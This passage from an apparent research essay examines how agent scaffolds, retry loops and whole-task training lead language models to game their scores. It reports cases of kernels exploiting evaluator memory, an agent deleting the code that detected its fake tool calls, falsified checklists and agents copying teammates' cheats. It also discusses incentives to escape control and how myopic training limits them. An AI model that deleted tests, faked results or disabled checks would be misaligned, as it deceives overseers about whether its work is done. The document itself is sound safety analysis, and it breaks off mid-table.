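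They think the advantage is large. They start from an estimate of about 10% for the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe if somebody builds human-level AI, and calculate that language agents could reduce this to about 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more cautious assumptions.

Their argument against reward tampering works well as long as the goal is stated only in words. In Cohen's terms, an instruction about Lego bricks refers to the box, not to a camera. A planner asked how to organise a Valentine's Day party has no reason to edit the file that contains the goal, because editing the file doesn't produce a party. The loop also cannot select for a score, because there isn't one.

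But developers usually want to know when the job is finished, so they add a check. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and that a failing grade should stop the agent and prompt an investigation of its language model. Stopping the agent this way applies very little selection to its plans. A developer might instead have the scaffold request new plans until one passes. If the model produces only bad plans and the grader wrongly passes 5% of them, the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is about 64%. The plan that passes will tend to be one that misleads the grader, even if the model never tried to mislead anyone.

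Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expect language agents to tell means from ends. An agent that needs keys to open chests will collect only as many keys as it has chests, whereas some agents trained by reinforcement learning kept collecting keys for no purpose. Passing tests is likewise a means to what developers want, which is working software. The stock-trading experiments test the same ability, with mixed results. After the temporary goal ended, most of the newer models recognised which goal now applied, and many put new money into the right stocks. But in the hardest runs, Menon and colleagues found that all the newer models except GPT-5.1 had trouble selling what they had bought for the old goal, so knowing that something was only a means did not reliably change what the agents did.

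Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments against the worry that the language model inside an agent could use the agent to pursue its own goals. The first is that the model has no reason to slant its outputs, because nobody tells it that they drive an agent. This premise no longer holds, since scaffolds such as Codex give the model a list of its tools. The second argument, which has held up better, is that the model's weights don't change during use, so any long-term scheme would have to pass through the agent's memory, where people can read it.

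They concede that reinforcement learning may produce better agents for tasks that need practice, and that it would then attract investment. They suggest using it only in separate modules for narrow skills. Developers have since gone much further, using it to train the language models themselves on whole tasks.

### Narrow services and short-term work

Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services with narrow jobs, none of which needs to be a general agent. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Joining such services together need not create a single agent with one goal, because there is no standard way to combine their goals and because some services exist to criticise the work of others. Drexler also accepts that people could combine services into something that does everything a single general agent could do, and that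 agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident.

His own example of a combined system is an engineering design service that generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again. This loop selects for a high score. When it designs bridges, it has no incentive to tamper with the simulator, because a drawing of a bridge cannot change the simulator. But a candidate program runs on a computer, perhaps the same one that holds the tests, so it may be able to access them. A service that is safe for designing bridges may therefore be unsafe for writing code, even if the models and the loop are identical.

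Drexler argues that penalising wasted effort during optimization will make services safer, since a system under pressure to save resources will drop anything outside its task. This is a reason to doubt that such a system would pursue elaborate schemes for gaining power, but it doesn't apply to deleting a test, which usually takes far less effort than fixing the bug. Pressure to save effort could even encourage deleting the test.

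The critics in Drexler's scheme work best when there are many of them, they differ from one another, and each makes a single decision without seeing the whole history. A scaffold that uses one model as both worker and reviewer, with a shared notes file and repeated rounds, has none of these advantages.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, divide work by how people can judge it. People can judge software or a bridge design on its own merits, but they can't judge a company's strategy with confidence until it has played out. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's value to come from the first kind of work, and they doubt that an AI chief executive would have much advantage over a human one with AI engineers and advisers. They argue that because the world is chaotic, beyond some point extra intelligence does little to improve a long-range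 plan. They also write that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals".

That is true of a single call but not of the predictor loop, and a point Barak and Edelman make elsewhere in their essay helps explain why. A cellular automaton is a grid of very simple cells that each react only to their neighbours, yet enough cells together can imitate any computer, so the limits of one cell stop mattering. The essay applies this idea to human societies, and it applies equally well to calls in a scaffold.

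The argument about chaos is a good reason to doubt that such a loop could outwit a government over ten years. It is not a reason to doubt that the loop could tamper with a test folder, because deleting a file there has the same effect every time.

Carlsmith makes a more careful case for short-term systems, arguing that much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as running brief experiments or looking for bugs, doesn't seem to require an AI with long-term goals. Even an ambitious long-term project might not. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but have no idea how. You ask an AI that cares only about your immediate response to propose a next step. If you can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to please you is to propose steps that lead to the money.

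If the AI can fool you, the likely result is a plan that looks good and doesn't work. You would lose money, but that is much better than getting a plan for taking over the world, so the short-sighted AI has a real advantage over one with a distant goal of its own. However, Carlsmith assumes in this example that the AI isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward process. That is reasonable when the reward is a thoughtful person's opinion of a written plan, but not when it comes from a file the agent has permission to edit, because even a weak system could then control its reward.

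### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not they use reinforcement learning. They define such an agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon (definition read out on the Center for AI Policy podcast, 2024).

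This definition does not require the algorithm to be a single trained model. Although the predictor would not qualify on its own, the predictor loop does if its horizon is long enough, because the model supplies the expectations and the scaffold supplies the preference. The loop also matches LawZero's *Michael Cohen* page, which says his results concern advanced algorithms that plan explicitly over the long term with a learned model of the world.

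The loop that prompts its model for what a careful engineer would do probably falls outside, since it selects actions by their resemblance to the engineer's, not by their results. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast that regulators could exempt systems that are basically pure imitations of people. He would even be happy for imitators to supervise other imitators, since he thinks the result would amount to an organisation of humans. He has no such confidence in agents trained by reinforcement to supervise each other, because one that seized control of its own reward could also set all its overseers' rewards to the maximum, leaving them no reason to object.

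The comparison with human organisations is a good one, but it is less reassuring about small-scale tampering. A manager who promotes whichever team reports the best test results will eventually promote some teams that removed the difficult tests, whether the teams are made up of people or perfect imitators of people.

A system can fall outside the definition and still have an incentive to tamper. A coding agent that retries for an hour until its tests pass probably isn't a long-term planning agent, because it may never compare two plans and an hour is hardly a long horizon. Yet it can meet all three conditions for tampering.

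An agent might have a written instruction to make a company as profitable as possible over five years, and a scaffold that has the model draft several plans and picks the most promising. Such an agent fits the definition well, but it may have no score to tamper with. The Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen* page describes his concern as being about systems that produce observations the agent is programmed to treat as informative about its goal. If the scaffold measures success by a figure in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet is such a system. If the goal is a fixed sentence and nothing measures progress, such a system is hard to find. The agent might still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't earn the company money when it isn't running.

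Cohen and colleagues are therefore right that the problem extends beyond reinforcement learning, but the problem they describe is mainly one of escaping control, of which reward tampering is one form. Cohen also told the podcast that a bad outcome doesn't follow directly from the definition. He thinks some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to build those.

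Cohen and colleagues propose forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and controlling the resources needed to build them. On the podcast, Cohen mentioned the amount of computation used in training as one rough measure of capability. This measure works poorly for composed systems, because a scaffold needs no training and may be only a few lines long. An imitator that was exempt on its own could become a long-term planning agent once somebody put it in the predictor loop, and a regulator would have to read the scaffold to find out.

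## Does a model with fixed weights start to game its score when a loop selects for it?

In several experiments, a model with fixed weights did start to game its score when a loop selected for high scores, including some in which the same model rarely did so alone. A scaffold can only keep what the model proposes, so it can cause this either by selecting the rare outputs that exploit the check or by making them more common through what it adds to the prompt, such as a score or a record of earlier work. The effect of selection is easiest to see in an older experiment with very simple learners.

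### How selection undid myopic training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive exists from whether a learner responds to it. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would eventually show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

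A news recommender might be scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. It would then score better if the readers who are hard to predict stopped visiting. That incentive exists however the recommender learns, but it stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with its later effect on who visits. Even if training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not pursue it, for instance because working out how to drive readers away is too hard.

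Myopic training works by hiding the incentive to rig later checks. To find out whether adding an outer loop reveals such an incentive, Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A second prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next. If that variance is more than 0.25, the program can lower its average error by making a worse second prediction.

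The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With the discount γ set to zero, training counts only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect.

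Under ordinary training, the learners passed both tests, almost never giving up current score for later score. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it scores each learner, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners still trained on the current step alone, but in large populations they often failed both tests.

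No learner has to look ahead for this to happen. A learner that happens to have been cooperating benefits from its own earlier move when it is scored, so it scores higher than the others and the outer loop copies it. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain such an outlier, and shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to copy one.

Some populations failed even when the outer loop selected after every step, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits the correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to have high rewards now. These agents do no reasoning, but the correlation has the same effect as the reasoning about copies in the button game.

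Two further experiments separated the explanations. In the first, a different outer loop optimised the total reward over an interval, and the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. In the second, Q-learning, a common method, was run with γ at zero and no outer loop, and it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Myopic training can therefore reveal a long-term incentive without outer selection if the learner's current and previous actions are correlated.

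Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made it change readers' interests more and shift the mix of readers faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so the less accurate ones apparently couldn't exploit the incentive.

These are toy problems, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agent's whole policy is a single number. Population-based training also copies learned parameters, so the population's weights change. Most loops around language models select only among texts, programs or versions of the scaffold. But the outer loop can still favour results that the model's own training never reinforced.

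### What choosing the best output does

Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the check in a fraction *p* of its outputs, and an exploit always scores higher than honest work. If a scaffold samples *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps an exploit is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Outputs compared | If 1% exploit the flaw | If 0.1% exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
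| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The model behaves the same way in every row. A developer who tested a few dozen single outputs might never see the exploit, even though their scaffold, choosing among a thousand, would return it most of the time.

The result is different when the check can only pass or fail an output and the scaffold stops at the first pass. If honest work passes with probability *q* on each attempt, the share of accepted outputs that are exploits is *p*/(*p* + *q*), however many retries the scaffold allows. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, that share is about 5%. If honest work passes only once in a thousand attempts and *p* is still 1%, the share is 91%. If the task is impossible, every accepted output is an exploit. Retry loops are therefore most dangerous on the hardest tasks, where developers are also most likely to use them.

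Many scaffolds also show the model its best earlier outputs and ask it for a better one. If one of those outputs is an exploit, *p* itself can rise.

### Loops that selected a cheat

The Japanese company Sakana AI has published three well-known cases, which provide rather different kinds of evidence.

The first is the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run experiments and write papers about them. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when experiments ran past a time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it made a program keep relaunching itself until someone had to intervene. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later account of the system, also reports the attempts to extend the time limit and attributes them to the lack of a proper sandbox, an environment that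 restricts what a program can do.

This is weak evidence about selection, because a time limit is a constraint, not a score, and many programmers would first try raising it. In the code Sakana AI released, a separate program enforces the limit, apparently out of the AI Scientist's reach, so it is unclear whether such an edit could have worked.

The AI CUDA Engineer is a clearer example of selection. It writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and keeps those that run fastest. Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that some were 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Import AI (2025) reports that an outside user then noticed that some kernels were bogus. In a statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid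 the correctness check in some cases.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this sort. The kernel does nothing, but it passes because the evaluation code reads its output from memory that already holds the correct answer. Doing nothing is extremely fast, so a loop that selects for speed will select this kernel over any that computes the answer.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana AI's follow-up on the problem, describes an evolutionary loop whose prompt contains up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. The models propose eight new kernels, other model calls filter out those that look faulty, and the scaffold runs four on real chips and adds the results to its archive. A fake kernel that passes the test can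 therefore appear in a later prompt as the fastest example for the models to improve on.

Lange and colleagues measured an average speedup of 3.13 times on the 200 benchmark tasks they tried. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws, and some individual kernels had faked speedups of 50 to 120 times. Cheating may not explain all of the difference, because some of the flawed tasks compared the kernels with needlessly slow code. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of Google's evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, also warns that the system may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores.

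The kernels exploited the existing check. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, went further and interfered with the information the check received. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the system's language model weights frozen. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers and those with few descendants, and has it modify its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of software problems, compared with 20% for the first.

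Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, tended to imitate tool use instead of running tools when its prompt grew very long. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case where it wrote a fake log of unit tests it had never run, then later treated the log as proof that its code worked. The researchers gave the system the task of stopping this behavior. Their scaffold added special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. A check lowered the score if those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, because that meant the model had imitated a tool call.

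Among the agents produced over 150 rounds, one actually reduced the fake tool calls and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had deleted the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

This is input tampering, but there is no proof that the model planned it. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log format. The model may have guessed the markers' purpose from the instruction to leave them alone, or it may only have been tidying up. Selection works the same way in either case and needs no foresight, because the check ran on the altered record and ranked the tampering agent above the honest one. Zhang and colleagues also found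 that such hacking was more frequent when the agent could read the checking functions, so the model's understanding of the check probably played some part.

A check can also be gamed when it is itself a language model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a case from ACES, a system for producing varied programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles and a second labelled each with the skills it required. The system aimed to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the first model began putting comments that claimed advanced skills were needed at the top of simple, unrelated code. The second model labelled the puzzles according to the comments, so the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only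 the code.

### Separating the loop from earlier training

None of these cases shows how much the loop contributed. The CUDA Engineer used OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which their developers had trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also received further training after it learned to predict text. Any of these models might already have learned to satisfy checks by whatever means worked. To measure the loop's effect, researchers have to run the same model without the loop, or at least with a weaker or different loop.

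*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested three leading models in five agent set-ups that repeatedly revised code to improve a visible score. The researchers also scored the code on tests the agents never saw, and counted an attempt as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The share of such attempts rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

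Hacking was therefore more common after more rounds of selection. The rise is much slower than the best-of-*n* formula would predict if every step had the same independent chance of producing a hack. Under that assumption, 26.4% after 10 steps would become about 95% after 100. Some tasks may have had no exploitable flaw, and successive revisions of one program are far from independent. The measure also counts a program as hacking if it happens to do better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, even if it contains no trick.

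An outer loop can also reduce hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the scaffold of another. The inner agent improves code using a score it can see. The outer loop evaluates each new scaffold with a different score, computed on data hidden from the inner agent, and keeps the scaffold only if that score improves. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

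The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash throughout. Srikanth and colleagues then measured how often it hacked its reward on kernel-writing tasks that had not been used in the selection. It did so 55% of the time with the original scaffold, 32% with the evolved scaffolds, and 39% with a scaffold that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

So the scaffold alone can greatly change a model's rate of hacking, in either direction. A likely reason for the fall is that a trick that exploits the visible check usually doesn't raise the score on hidden data, so encouraging such tricks gave a scaffold no advantage in the outer loop's selection. The rates come from one kind of task, and the difference between 39% and 32% is modest.

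### Showing a model its score

A loop can also encourage gaming by feeding the model its results. Suppose an agent is told to increase engagement on social media and can see how its earlier posts performed. If the angry ones did best, it may write angrier ones, although its weights haven't changed and nobody asked it to. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because the model adapts to the score through the text in its prompt. Pan and co-authors published two early papers on the subject in 2024.

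In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested the effect directly on five tasks that Denison and colleagues had designed to be gameable. The ways to game them ranged from flattering the user to rewriting the code that computes the reward. In one of the harder tasks, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist file so that it appeared to have finished work it had not done.

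In the loop, the model attempts the task and sees its reward. If the reward is too low, the scaffold asks it to reflect on how to do better and lets it try again with the whole history in context. The comparison was a single attempt with no feedback. GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with the loop. GPT-4o did it in about 0.2% of single attempts. Among the larger models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate with the loop reached 97%.

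More attempts alone would produce some increase. But with zero cases in 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o mini's true rate was probably no higher than about 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist in only about 0.3% of runs. The feedback therefore seems to have made the model more likely to cheat on each new attempt.

It isn't clear which part of the feedback led the model to cheat. The loop showed the model its low reward and also asked it how to do better. An honest attempt could not earn a high reward, so a model trying to raise its reward had few options besides cheating. On a task where honest work could earn a high reward, reflection might more often lead to better work. The o1 models found the cheat sooner and more often than GPT-4o mini, but they were more capable and also more heavily trained with reinforcement learning, so the results cannot separate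 the effects of capability and training.

In the last task, the agent could cheat in the most serious way, by editing the file that computed its reward. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini ever did this from reflection alone. It happened only after McKee-Reid and colleagues changed GPT-4o mini's weights by fine-tuning it on successful cheats from the earlier tasks, and even then very rarely.

This gap matters because falsifying a checklist and rewriting a reward function are both tampering, and the second may take only a one-line edit. A loop that makes checklist falsification, the easier kind, common in some models may still never lead them to rewrite a reward function. However, 10,000 single attempts also failed to show that GPT-4o mini would falsify a checklist, so not seeing a behavior in a limited number of runs is only modest evidence that it won't happen.

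### Agents that see one another's work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent was a separate session of a model with fixed weights, and about four-fifths used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. Vaid told agents not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, usually by returning the wrong answer it expected.

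Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

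Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing that a loop's rules can create an incentive. The agents had seen no cheating and received no scores. Learning what the system would accept was enough to raise cheating from about 6% to 44%.

Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated. Among agents whose record contained only honest work, 4% did. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

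| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

These agents might have been pursuing acceptance or just copying working code. Vaid tried to distinguish the two by changing only the label. Agents copied the cheat much more often when the label was "accepted" than when it was "rejected" or missing. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. So the agents responded to what the system seemed to reward.

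But many agents copied cheats that had earned nothing. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. This looks more like imitation, but it doesn't rule out an interest in the score, because each agent could run the visible tests itself and see its code pass.

In another experiment, agents saw evidence that honest work would fail but no example of cheating to copy. Their record showed six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

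The effect depended heavily on what remained in the prompt. Agents first worked on a problem whose record either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, then moved on to a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect mostly disappeared without the earlier conversation, as one would expect if the weights had not changed. A scaffold that carries the full history forward would preserve much more of it.

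Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents worked honestly, and the record carried no labels. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating evidently doesn't spread through every network that contains a cheater.

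Honest agents also had some influence. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Most of these experiments began with a planted cheat, and all the problems were impossible to solve honestly, so *q* in the retry formula was zero. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would cheat on ordinary work. Most of the cheating was reward hacking, in which agents wrote code to fit the faulty test. Few needed to change the test itself.

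A large group of agents can also find its own exploit. tbreak, a technology news site, describes a Google DeepMind study of about 100 agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of what they had learned. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and the agents used it to get fake proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

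### Was the model already inclined to cheat?

Vaid and McKee-Reid et al. each compared the same models with and without the loop, so earlier training cannot explain the differences they found. Reflection, the acceptance sentence and the shared record each increased cheating without changing the model's weights. The studies of longer loops and evolved scaffolds support the same conclusion less directly, because every agent in them was already running in some kind of loop.

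Earlier training could still determine how strongly a model reacts. A sentence about passing tests might affect gpt-5.6-luna so strongly because its training rewarded passing tests. In that case, the loop would be triggering a habit that reinforcement had created, and a model without that training might still behave honestly when given the same sentence.

Vaid's comparison of models offers only hints. The effect was very large in gpt-4.1, which Lange and colleagues class as a conventional model, so it is not confined to models that reason at length before answering. It also appeared in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. But the Llama model had been tuned to follow instructions, and gpt-4.1 had further training too, so neither is a pure predictor of human text.

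Claude Opus 5.5's clean record suggests that some training can keep a model from gaming its score even when a loop selects for it. The ranking of developers may depend on the test, though. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

None of these studies compared a model trained only to predict text with a version trained on whole tasks, using the same scaffolds, scores and records for both. A pure predictor follows instructions poorly and might fail most of the problems, so researchers making this comparison would also have to check that it could carry out the cheat.

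## What does training on whole tasks add?

Running a model in a loop can bring out a cheat that it already produces occasionally, but doesn't change the model's weights. Training on whole tasks does, so a cheat that earned a high final reward during training becomes more likely on later tasks, perhaps in a different scaffold with no score in the prompt. The steps that prepared for the cheat also become more likely, even if they earned no reward at the time.

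### How a final reward reaches the first step

Credit assignment is the job of deciding which of an agent's actions deserve credit for the result. The usual methods barely attempt it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) names group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a single reward *R*. It then calculates how each attempt did compared with the group:

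advantage = (*R* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a version for long tasks in which every token the model produces during an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the login bug. One attempt fixes the bug, two delete the failing test, and five fail. The three that pass get a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +1.3, and the failures get an advantage of about −0.8. Training then makes everything in the three passing attempts more likely, including the deletions. This happens even if the model did not foresee what deleting the test would do, for example if it removed the file by mistake.

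Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, objects that a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Giving every action the same credit also rewards a deletion at turn 3 if the run ends well.

Credit can also cross the points where a summary replaces the agent's history. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes training that applies a single advantage to every segment of the run and to the summaries. A call that writes a note can therefore earn credit for what a later call does with it, which myopic training prevents.

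Repeated training also does something that a retry loop cannot. In the earlier retry example, with exploits in 1% of attempts and a 20% pass rate for honest work, the share of exploits among accepted results stayed at about 5%. Now suppose that after each round, training makes the model imitate its own successful attempts. The odds of an exploit grow fivefold every round:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that exploit the flaw |
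|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 97% |

Real updates are much smaller, and honest work usually improves as well. If honest attempts pass with probability *q*, the odds of an exploit rather than an honest attempt grow by a factor of 1/*q* per round, so they stop growing once honest attempts always pass. If the model can't learn to do a task honestly, exploits come to dominate its attempts.

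More precise credit assignment would not solve this and could make it worse, because if tampering earned the reward, a more precise method would be better at crediting the tampering. Yin and colleagues have the model cite the turns that mattered most, then give extra weight to a cited action if the model cites it in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones. In the login example, that rule would favour deleting the test, which worked twice, over the honest fix, which worked once. Yin and colleagues also warn that a model could game the citations, for instance by citing every turn.

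Giving the agent a reward at every turn doesn't make the training myopic. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a method that scores each turn separately but also credits early turns with part of the final result. Training can therefore still reward an early step that weakens the final check.

### How common this training became

Zhang traces two waves of training on whole tasks. In the first, models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason by being rewarded for a correct final answer. The whole task was to produce one long piece of text, and the model took no actions in the world along the way. The second wave applied the same method to agents that browse, use tools and write software, and Zhang says it had "exploded" by 2025. These tasks run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up for repairing real software, agents averaged about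 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

Zhang also collected 56 new credit-assignment methods for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 31 were wholly or partly for agents, 21 for reasoning and 4 for groups of agents. Yin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, write that developers commonly train agents with rewards that can be checked automatically, and typically give only a sparse final reward, because more detailed supervision is expensive to define and collect. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) also notes that in many real tasks the reward comes only at the end.

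This is good evidence about research practice but weaker evidence about any particular product, because companies keep most of their training methods secret. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that the training of leading models typically includes reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, but that outsiders cannot isolate its effect. Outsiders who want to measure it have to train a model themselves.

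### Changing only the horizon

The most informative experiments keep the rewards the same and change only how many earlier actions each reward reinforces. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues did this with a Google DeepMind language model and a toy grid. They based their prediction on the theorem about control incentives.

Let *a*(*i*) be the action at step *i*, *s*(*i*) the situation it produces, *r*(*i*) the immediate reward, *A*(*i*) the overseer's approval, and *T* the last step. Where ordinary training adds up discounted rewards to the end of the episode, MONA (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) looks for behaviour that maximises the expected value of

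*r*(*i*) + *A*(*i*)

The theorem states that when an ordinary agent chooses *a*(*i*), it has a control incentive over *s*(*i*), …, *s*(*T*) and *r*(*i*), …, *r*(*T*). A MONA agent has a control incentive over *s*(*i*), *r*(*i*) and *A*(*i*), but over nothing later.

The proof looks for chains of cause and effect. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity exactly when a chain runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts. For every later step *j* there is a chain

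*a*(*i*) → *s*(*i*) → *s*(*i*+1) → … → *s*(*j*) → *r*(*j*)

In ordinary training, the reward *r*(*j*) helps reinforce the earlier action *a*(*i*), so the agent could gain by controlling anything on the causal path between them. Under MONA, *a*(*i*) can still affect *r*(*j*), but *r*(*j*) does not reinforce *a*(*i*).

The theorem describes what the training rewards, so, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a model could still carry out a multi-step hack that the training never encouraged, because of a character it acquired in some other way. They also cannot prove that a shorter horizon always means less hacking. An agent that looks *M* steps ahead might find a longer hack by accident if the preparation for it happens to be rewarded within *M* steps. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks. That seems right for elaborate hacks, but less so for simple ones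 such as deleting a file.

### Easy tests and coded summaries

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the second step back to the first.

In the test-writing experiment, the agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, whose score was the fraction of the agent's tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test grade had a tenth of the weight of the program score.

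Those rules make easy tests very attractive over the whole task. Suppose the agent writes varied tests and then a 300-character program that passes six of them, or writes ten correct tests that all have the same answer and then a 100-character program that always returns it. (The outcomes are invented; the scoring is from the experiment, leaving out small formatting adjustments.)

| | Grade for the tests | Score for the program | Reward that reinforces the tests under MONA | Under ordinary training |
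|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
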